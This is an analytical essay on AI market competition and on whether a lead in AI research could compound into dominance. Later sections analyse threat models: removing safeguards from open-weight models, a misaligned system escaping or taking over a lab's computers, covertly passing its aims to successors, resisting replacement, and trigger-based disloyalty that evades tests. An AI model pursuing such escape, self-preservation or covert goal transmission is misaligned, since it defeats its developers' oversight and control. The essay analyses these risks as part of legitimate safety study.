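Falling prices suggest that no AI company can charge much for an old capability for long. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

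The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% in three months. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium until competitors arrive. Since the best open-weight models take about three months to catch up, a lab has roughly one quarter to earn most of that premium before it needs a better model.

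Buyers have gained less than the 13-fold figure implies. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices to build a price index. It finds that the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale fell by about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers charge for every token (a fragment of text). Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure applies to a buyer who accepts last year's ability and always switches to the cheapest model that offers it. Many buyers want the best model available, and its makers face less pressure to cut prices.

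Spending patterns fit this distinction. According to Yue, open-weight models processed 19% of American businesses' tokens in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, against $0.70 for closed models. Their share of spending should then be

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 4.2%,

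so the low price explains almost the whole difference. Open-weight models can take over a large part of the work without taking much money from the leaders. Nor do falling costs help only the followers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading labs' own models also keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability, and considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks for that reason. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

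### User data

Data from users does not appear to be decisive. ChatGPT has had the most users since 2022, yet OpenAI has repeatedly lost first place in quality, and Moonshot nearly caught up with far fewer users.

Data can help a leading company without widening its lead. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, describe a loop in which a larger user base produces more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Whether this loop keeps widening the lead depends on how much each additional piece of data improves the model. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data improves a model by the same amount. A company with ten times as many users as its rival then always stays ahead by that amount. Zhang and Zhang add that rapid technical progress can prevent stable dominance.

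The loop may become stronger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly and continuously on users' reactions. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't see how most people use them, so it would have less to learn from. This should show first in coding, because a programmer either keeps the suggested code or deletes it. The market for coding tools is already very concentrated, but the leaders may simply have better models, and sales figures can't separate that explanation from the effect of user feedback.

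### What it costs to switch

Switching costs also arise from what customers learn. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company, called the deployer, that builds a product on someone else's AI model. In the first period, only one model is available. The deployer pays to adapt it and learns its strengths and typical mistakes along the way, which makes the next version of the same model cheaper to adapt. In the second period, a rival offers a competing model.

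Suppose adapting an unfamiliar model costs $100,000, and experience cuts the cost of adapting the familiar one to $40,000. To win the deployer over, a rival's model must be worth at least $60,000 more to it, or be that much cheaper. If half of the saving carries over to other models, adapting the rival's costs $70,000 and its disadvantage shrinks to $30,000. Xu and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a deployer is harder to retain when more of its experience carries over to other models.

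The first developer can respond by changing its fee and its openness, meaning how much it publishes to help people adapt its model. Some of what it publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. When experience matters little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, it keeps the fee high but publishes less. When experience matters a great deal, it cuts the fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it, which lets the developer publish more again. A cheap and fairly open model may therefore be a sign that its developer expects to lock customers in. A law requiring full openness could backfire in this last case, because the developer might give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee at once.

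The model assumes that the quality of the underlying AI models doesn't change, but they improve every few months, which can easily outweigh a saving on adaptation. The available evidence suggests switching is usually easy but sometimes expensive. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Marshall's survey found that 69% of businesses with OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 38% of those with Anthropic's. Agents may create stronger ties than chatbots do, because a business connects them to its own data and procedures.

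American companies' adoption of Chinese models is evidence against lock-in. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' finding that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Yue reports that Chinese models receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, with Kimi alone receiving 61%. Meta's Llama, which led open models in 2023 and 2024, has fallen to 7%.

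The committees' chairmen fear that the new choice will be as hard to reverse as the adoption of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They report that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This resembles the pattern Farrell and Klemperer describe, in which firms offer bargains first and charge more later. The chairmen want the government to support American alternatives, so they have a reason to stress the danger. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides, though it may have to pay for the next version.

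### The layers beneath the models

AI developers depend on suppliers whose markets change leaders much less often than the market for AI models does. Most developers rent computers from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have well over half of that business. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. When one lab overtakes another, both usually keep buying from the same suppliers.

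In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) identifies four points at which large technology companies could hold back competitors: computing power, data, access to models, and the distribution of finished products. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so a cloud company can profit from a lab both by renting it computing power and as a shareholder. Korinek and Vipra warned that large technology companies might deny computing power or data to labs they don't own.

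A shortage of computing power can force a successful newcomer to turn away customers within days. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its capacity. It planned to publish the model's weights later that month. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that this could help because other organisations could then run the model on their own computers. The model would spread, but the companies that own the computers would also gain from it.

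Owning chips and clouds has not guaranteed success in selling the models that run on them. Google designs its own AI chips, runs one of the largest clouds, builds leading models and can offer them to billions of people through its search engine and phones. Distribution seems to have helped it with consumers, who often choose Gemini because it works well with Google's other products. Yet its share of business spending on model access fell by more than half in a year, while Anthropic, which has no comparable cloud business, widened its lead. That result doesn't fit the strongest version of Moggi's argument, in which control of infrastructure decides who leads. It does fit a weaker version, because Anthropic's growth brings more business to the clouds it rents from.

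The cost of competing keeps rising. Menlo estimates that developers spend $102.5 billion a year building models. It also estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for each dollar that goes into developing it. This ratio leaves out the cost of running the models, so it is not a profit margin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of businesses' AI spending in 2026, up from 50% the year before.

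Growth may also be slowing. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October. At that rate, spending would grow by about 22% in a year, compared with the more than fourfold increase Menlo found over the past year. If revenue disappoints, companies with other profitable businesses can withstand the shortfall longest, while some independent labs might have to sell themselves to a cloud company. A slump could therefore leave the market more concentrated than a boom would.

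### A crowded market and a single system

Market shares measure spending, which can be a poor guide to how much work an AI system does. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba and pays it nothing. On Menlo's figures, Qwen has 3% of business spending on open models, or about 0.1% of spending on all models. Brand names can also hide whose model a product uses. The coding company Anysphere sold a model called Composer 2 as its own, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an outside developer discovered this.

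Competition also limits a company's prices much more than its system's capabilities. A lab with 10% of the market can't raise its prices far, but its model may be just as good at hacking or persuasion as the market leader's. If some system became able to take power from people, a three-month lag suggests that several others would soon be able to do the same.

Having several AI developers rather than one could make the world safer or more dangerous. Rival systems of similar ability might detect a misaligned one and help people stop it, if they were still working for people. But more developers also means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power for itself. The risk that at least one does so is 5% with one developer, 19% with four and 51% with fourteen. Real developers use similar methods and copy one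 another, so their failures would probably not be independent. The total risk might then be lower than these figures, but several systems would be more likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

Open-weight models weaken any one company's control, but they also make a harmful system harder to withdraw. Bot Mutiny reports that stripping most of the safeguards from Zhipu's model cost an estimated $4,400 and reduced the share of dangerous requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A developer can shut down a closed model that runs on its own computers, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, copies can keep running even after the developer loses its customers or goes out of business.

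## Whether a lead in AI would compound into dominance

So far no AI developer has pulled steadily away from the others. One still might, because AI systems have begun to do the research that produces better AI systems. Older technologies helped improve themselves only in a limited way. Engineers have long used computers to design faster chips, for example, but the computers never replaced the engineers. If AI can replace AI researchers, a developer with a better system also has better researchers, and can use them to extend its lead.

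The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if good ideas become hard enough to find, machines could do all the research and still improve more slowly each year.

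### A growth equation

Let *x* measure how much a developer's AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so that doubling *x* is as useful as doubling the number of chips. Suppose it grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*^*p*.

Here *k* reflects the resources a developer puts into research, and *p* measures how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate, *k*·*x*^(*p* − 1). As *x* rises, the growth rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays the same if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

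The table gives the leader's *x* divided by the follower's when the leader starts at 1.1, the follower starts at 1.0, and both have the same *k*.

| | Start | *t* = 0.8/*k* | *t* = 0.9/*k* | *t* = 10/*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| *p* = 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 11 | – |

The last cell is empty because with *p* = 2 the leader's *x* becomes infinite shortly after *t* = 0.9/*k*. No real system could do that, so growth of this kind must eventually run into a limit.

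In all three cases, the follower reaches any given level a fixed time after the leader did. The equation contains neither the date nor the rival's position, so the follower simply retraces the leader's path. Suppose the delay is three months. With *p* = 2, the leader's explosion then comes 30 months after the start and the follower's comes at 33 months. The ratio between them at any moment is

1 + (delay / time left until the leader's explosion).

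The leader is twice as capable as the follower three months before the explosion, 4 times as capable one month before and 11 times as capable nine days before. If a physical limit stops growth at a capability of 1,000, the follower is still at about 11 when the leader reaches the limit, so the leader is 92 times as capable. The follower reaches the same limit three months later.

To become dominant, the leader therefore has to use its compounding lead before the delay runs out, for instance by sabotaging the follower's research or taking control of its chips. If the leader only stays ahead, the follower catches up as soon as growth stops.

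The delay is fixed only if the leader and follower have the same *k*. If more chips or staff make the leader's *k* 20% higher, the ratio eventually settles at 1.44 when *p* is 0.5, but grows without limit when *p* is 1.

### Copying, theft and shared suppliers

A follower can also copy the leader. Suppose copying closes the gap at a rate of 20% a month, on top of the follower's own research. With *p* = 1, the ratio then always shrinks towards 1. With *p* = 2, it shrinks only while the follower's growth from its own research is below 20% a month, and rises after that. The short lags of recent years therefore don't show that followers could keep up if progress became much faster but copying didn't.

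Theft could close the gap at once. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026) that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. But a thief would gain only the leader's *x*, not its *k*. With *p* = 1, a thief with half the leader's research resources would start level and then grow half as fast.

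Nvidia is a shared supplier, so its next chip raises *k* for everyone who can buy it, but a lab with more revenue can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computing power, and consider it clearly under way within individual firms.

### One project or many

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. An AI that does its own research adds to that effort and skill. Whether one project would then dominate depends on how long the takeoff (the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it) lasts compared with the gap between projects. In past technological races, the gap was typically a few months to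 a few years. If the takeoff lasted days, the leader would probably finish before any other project had begun, but if it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

Bostrom's comparison is consistent with the growth equation, where a three-month lead produces a large ratio in capability only in the last few months. To dominate the world, the leader would still have to turn that capability into weapons, money or political control, and some of that takes time however clever the planner is. A follower with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack.

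Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about a related question on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, build an AI able to rewrite itself, and outgrow the rest of the world. His main precedent was the human brain, which differs only modestly in design from a chimpanzee's but is far more powerful. Hanson, an economist, expected gains to spread, because he thought progress comes mostly from many small improvements that people sell, copy and combine. He argued that this is why no firm or city has ever outgrown the whole world economy, even during the industrial revolution, and that an AI project that kept to itself would lose access to everyone else's improvements.

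Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, which planned a new panel on the subject for October 2026, according to a sponsor's note in *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026). The industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected, with several large companies at a similar level and buying from the same suppliers. But one general design has turned out to handle a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Neither observation settles their main disagreement, because AI does not yet do most of the research and they disagree about what happens once it does.

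In August 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that one country could outgrow all the others combined without using force if AI made growth accelerate, because the country furthest along an accelerating path grows fastest. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 10%, would produce more than the rest of the world combined in under seven years. Other countries could copy its technology, and shortages of land, energy or materials might slow it first and let them catch up. It might escape those shortages if it was the first to exploit resources in space. A country is also better placed than a company to keep a lead, since it can ban exports of chips and has an army to protect its laboratories.

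### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence about the feedback itself comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to a summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

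The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that copying could narrow its lead.

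Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

The 80% figure is contested. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power used for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more of it so that they could test more ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

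software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. By Tadepalli's calculation, allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Even if AI caused the purchase of that computing power, a rival can make the same purchase, and a lab can't repeat it indefinitely without more money and chips, so it is poor evidence that software improvements can sustain themselves.

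Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested AI on a narrower skill, choosing experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for training a small model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. The benchmark for each task was the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts working under the same rules.

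Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time, though the plausible range runs from barely more efficient to more than four times as efficient. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

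But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models reached good answers much sooner but did not find dramatically better ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the human submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for a real invention. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by roughly half.

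The test did not cover choosing which problem to work on, and AI seems weaker there. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with a leading political scientist and found that the models designed better studies but mostly did not pick better questions. This kind of judgment is also hard to score. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time.

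### Compute and harder ideas

One main reason the feedback could weaken is that research needs computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If AI supplied a thousand times as much labour but the chips for experiments stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress about 45 times as fast. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing, the extra labour would add nothing once the chips were fully occupied. Economists have tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, but their results are inconclusive.

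The *TasteVal* result is important because better judgment can partly make up for scarce chips. A researcher who needs half as many experiments in effect has twice the computing power. More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model reason at length between experiments, it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. They used so few tasks that the gain could be due to chance.

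The other reason is diminishing returns. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers, because the easier improvements come first. Studies of software have found something similar when they leave out AI's own contribution. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, but the labs had also hired rapidly and bought far more chips.

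AI may also speed up only part of AI development. Suppose training a model has two stages, each taking half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that stage ten times as efficient, training still takes 55% of the original computing power, and further improvements to that stage can't bring it below half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the other stage. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but in a growth spurt the bottleneck might not be obvious until shortly before progress stalled.

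### Which exponent the evidence supports

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, using an index of general ability compiled by Epoch AI. With outside resources fixed, progress would accelerate if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports that the actual figure was about 9%, roughly 60% of what was needed, and noted that it had been rising.

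The value of *p* this implies depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If a fixed team without AI would add the same absolute amount to *x* every year, *p* would be 0 without AI's help and about 0.6 with it. If the team would add less each year, *p* would be lower, so in both cases it would be below 1.

METR's later findings point to a higher value. Lifland and colleagues convert them into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. Estimates of how much algorithms improve in a year range from about 3-fold to 10-fold. If the growth rate rose 1.7-fold while *x* rose 10-fold, and nothing else changed, then

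*p* = 1 + ln 1.7 / ln 10 ≈ 1.2.

If *x* tripled, *p* would be about 1.5. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, the two values fall to about 1.15 and 1.3. All of these values are probably too high, because the AI researchers improved partly through larger training runs, which required money and chips, and because the growth of staff and experiments hid some of the diminishing returns.

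The evidence thus fits a *p* somewhat below 1 until recently and perhaps close to 1 now. It doesn't yet establish whether *p* is above or below 1, and none of it supports a value as high as 2. How fast a lead grows depends heavily on this value. With *p* = 1.2, a leader that starts 10% ahead is only 48% ahead by the time the follower has improved a thousandfold. With *p* = 2, the same leader grows without limit before the follower has improved twelvefold.

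Full automation could raise *p* further. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measure of experimental skill to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. They found that progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to humans, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. They describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

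Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In the AI Futures Project's November update, all the contributors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7-fold or more by November. METR's report was their biggest single reason to expect faster progress. But such a large surprise is also a reason to trust their forecasting model less, and they had not settled on an explanation for it.

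Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the terms used here, Erdil can accept that *p* may rise above 1 for a time but doubts that it would stay there long enough for that much improvement, and a single year of faster progress at one company can't settle whether it would.

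### Whose lead it would be

The leads discussed so far belong to laboratories or countries, not to AI systems. Even an AI system that does a laboratory's research has no power of its own as long as its owners decide what it works on and can stop it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

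A misaligned system that escaped would lose most of its advantage in research. Research takes chips, both to run copies of the system and to test their ideas, so by Greenblatt's formula a system with 1% of its laboratory's computing power would progress at about 1% of the speed. The laboratory, meanwhile, could keep improving its other systems. The escaped system would have kept the benefit of compounding growth only by staying inside the laboratory or taking over its computers.

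An AI system could gain power even if it stayed with its developers. If it designed its successors, chose their training data and checked their behaviour, it might pass its own aims on to them without its owners noticing. It would have to solve a version of its developers' own problem, since a successor might end up with different aims. Christiano thinks that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He also thinks humans would have little chance of competing with such a system, even if it had trained entirely inside a data centre.

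Close competition between labs makes it less likely that one of them will dominate, but it may also make them less willing to stop. Christiano warns that if China stole a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American labs could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

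## Whether what brings down firms would bring down an AI system

A firm can lose its position because customers leave, staff resign, a founder dies or a court breaks it up. An AI system that held power for its own aims might have no customers, staff or founder, and it might ignore court orders. But it could also lose power in ways that have no close equivalent for a firm.

### Customers, new models and old habits

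Disruption and products that bypass a network both bring down firms by drawing away their customers. They therefore threaten an AI system only while it needs willing users, and a system running on stolen computers does not need willing users.

The replacement effect could also apply to AI systems, in a different form. A monopolist may hold back a new product that would cut into its existing profits, and an AI system may hold back a better AI system that might have different aims and replace it. Holding back is safe only if nobody else builds a better system. An AI system with rivals would have to choose between falling behind them and risking its own replacement.

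Its developers might replace it sooner. AI companies release new models every few months, and a system hidden inside a laboratory would have to pass its aims on to each successor. If it has a 95% chance of doing so each time, and the laboratory trains three models a year, its aims have about a 60% chance of surviving ten replacements, which would take a little over three years. A system that took charge of training its successors could improve those odds.

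Firms can also fail because their knowledge sits in departments and routines that resist change. An AI system might relearn faster than a department can, but Robin Hanson doubts that digital minds would avoid decay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values, and that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots". Old programs fail mostly because the machines and other programs around them change, and each repair tends to make the next one harder. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* extends the point to empires and to industries with too little competition or too much regulation.

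A decaying firm loses its position because a healthier rival can take its place. An AI system without rivals could become slow and wasteful and still stay in power, so Hanson's point is strongest if the system still has competitors.

### Exact copies and fixed aims

Agency problems, succession and departing staff all arise because institutions have to work through people. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a world where institutions don't have to, because AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They conclude that an institution run by such systems could probably pursue a fixed goal for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They focus mainly on feasibility, but also give reasons to think that at least some people would want a high degree of stability.

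Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written rules do this badly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought of a new technology, whereas a stored mind can answer such questions. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

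Accidental damage is easy to guard against. Suppose each copy of the stored mind has a 1% chance of corruption. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that the majority is corrupt is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents would also protect the mind against an earthquake or a fire.

Even with perfect storage, a system can change its aims as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original and running it for difficult decisions. The institution could give several such copies the evidence in different orders, and if their answers differed, it would know that the order had influenced them. It could frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could check the results. Finnveden and colleagues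 think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift with these methods, though they can't rule out every source of it.

Tests could miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal its testers can't fake. The signal could be the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Supervisors might step in whenever such a signal appeared, or read the system's internal workings for signs of disloyalty. A very cautious institution could avoid unsettling ideas altogether by halting philosophy and even technology. It would be stable but stagnant, which again is safe only if it has no rivals.

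The argument also concerns people who have learned to control an AI system's aims. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A misaligned system exists because somebody failed to control its aims, and the system might fail in the same way when it tried to improve itself. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could solve an easier version of this problem, because it could use slow and expensive methods while it kept everyone else from building competitors. A system in hiding lacks the time and money for such methods.

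Exact copies of an AI system would start with the same aims, but they might not cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues note that digital copies of one person could conflict because each would want its own happiness. An AI system that mainly wants to keep itself running would have the same problem, since each copy would want to save itself. Copies of a system that wants some outcome in the world, such as the largest possible number of solved equations, would have no such reason to fight. Copies can't resign and join a competitor, but a thief who stole one would get the equivalent of the whole staff.

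Uniformity also creates risk, because copies can share the same flaws. The calculation with three and five copies assumed independent errors. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a flaw that every copy shares, no number of copies can bring the risk below 0.1%. A trick that fools one exact copy also fools the rest, which is less likely among a company's employees because their minds differ. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty here, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. The system could make its copies differ, but the more they differ, the more likely their aims are to diverge.

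### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill illustrates what the end of death could do for a ruler by imagining that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. There would be no fight over the succession, and no officers would betray the regime.

It is uncertain how much longer a regime would last if its ruler did not age. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons first. If a ruler has a 1% chance of dying each year and a 9% chance of falling to a coup, the average reign is about ten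 years, and removing the risk of death would extend it to about eleven.

MacAskill expects other causes of change to disappear. Rulers could choose the preferences of the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps even of children. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely.

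Nobody would need all these protections at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. If they use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, they may never lose power. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth for good.

A ruler can keep power indefinitely only if the risk of losing it shrinks fast enough. The table compares a ruler whose risk stays at 10% each period with one whose risk starts at 10% and halves each period.

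| Periods | Still in power, constant risk | Still in power, halving risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 81% |
| No limit | 0% | 81% |

The last figure is the product (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)…, which levels off at about 0.81. Nearly nine tenths of the total risk falls in the first three periods, so opponents who wait beyond that have little chance left.

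If periods get longer but the risk in each stays the same, loss is still certain eventually. With a 10% risk per period, and periods that start at 10 years and double each time, the ruler has a 48% chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years. A small risk that never shrinks also makes loss certain eventually, even if the rest of the risk halves each period. If every period carries an extra 0.5% risk on top of the halving risk, the chance of lasting 100 periods falls to about 49%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 is about 0.5%.

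Risk does not fall nearly as steeply for firms as it does in the halving case. The largest fall in hazard found among listed companies was 35%, between the ages of 5 and 25. But the law stops a firm from using a good decade to disable its competitors, whereas MacAskill's rulers would do exactly that. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached escape velocity, because the values in their constitution have survived in modified form for over 250 years, but this is a single case, and it comes to mind because those values lasted.

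### What it could not do without

A risk that never shrinks could come from anything the system needs but doesn't control, such as chips. If a tenth of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them, only about an eighth are left after twenty years. Replacing them takes mines, power stations and extremely complex factories, all of which still need people. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this dependence by assuming that their AI systems can do any job a human can. A real system would have to keep people working for it until it had enough robots and factories, and until then they could refuse.

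In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace argues that intelligence alone might not bring much power. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from other people's knowledge, trade and institutions. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat cleverer than a person would probably not outdo a whole society by itself.

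An AI system would have to gain power by taking part in society, where it starts with serious handicaps. It has no vote and owns no property, and its owner receives whatever it earns. Grace concedes that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and that they might persuade people to give them rights. These handicaps are therefore more likely to slow the growth of AI-held power than to prevent it.

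Rivals may also threaten an AI system as much as they threaten a firm. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument covers how it would keep power, not how it would get it. Many powers without such dominance have fallen to rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century to Spanish invaders and their local allies. People might form a similar coalition with AI systems that still worked for them.

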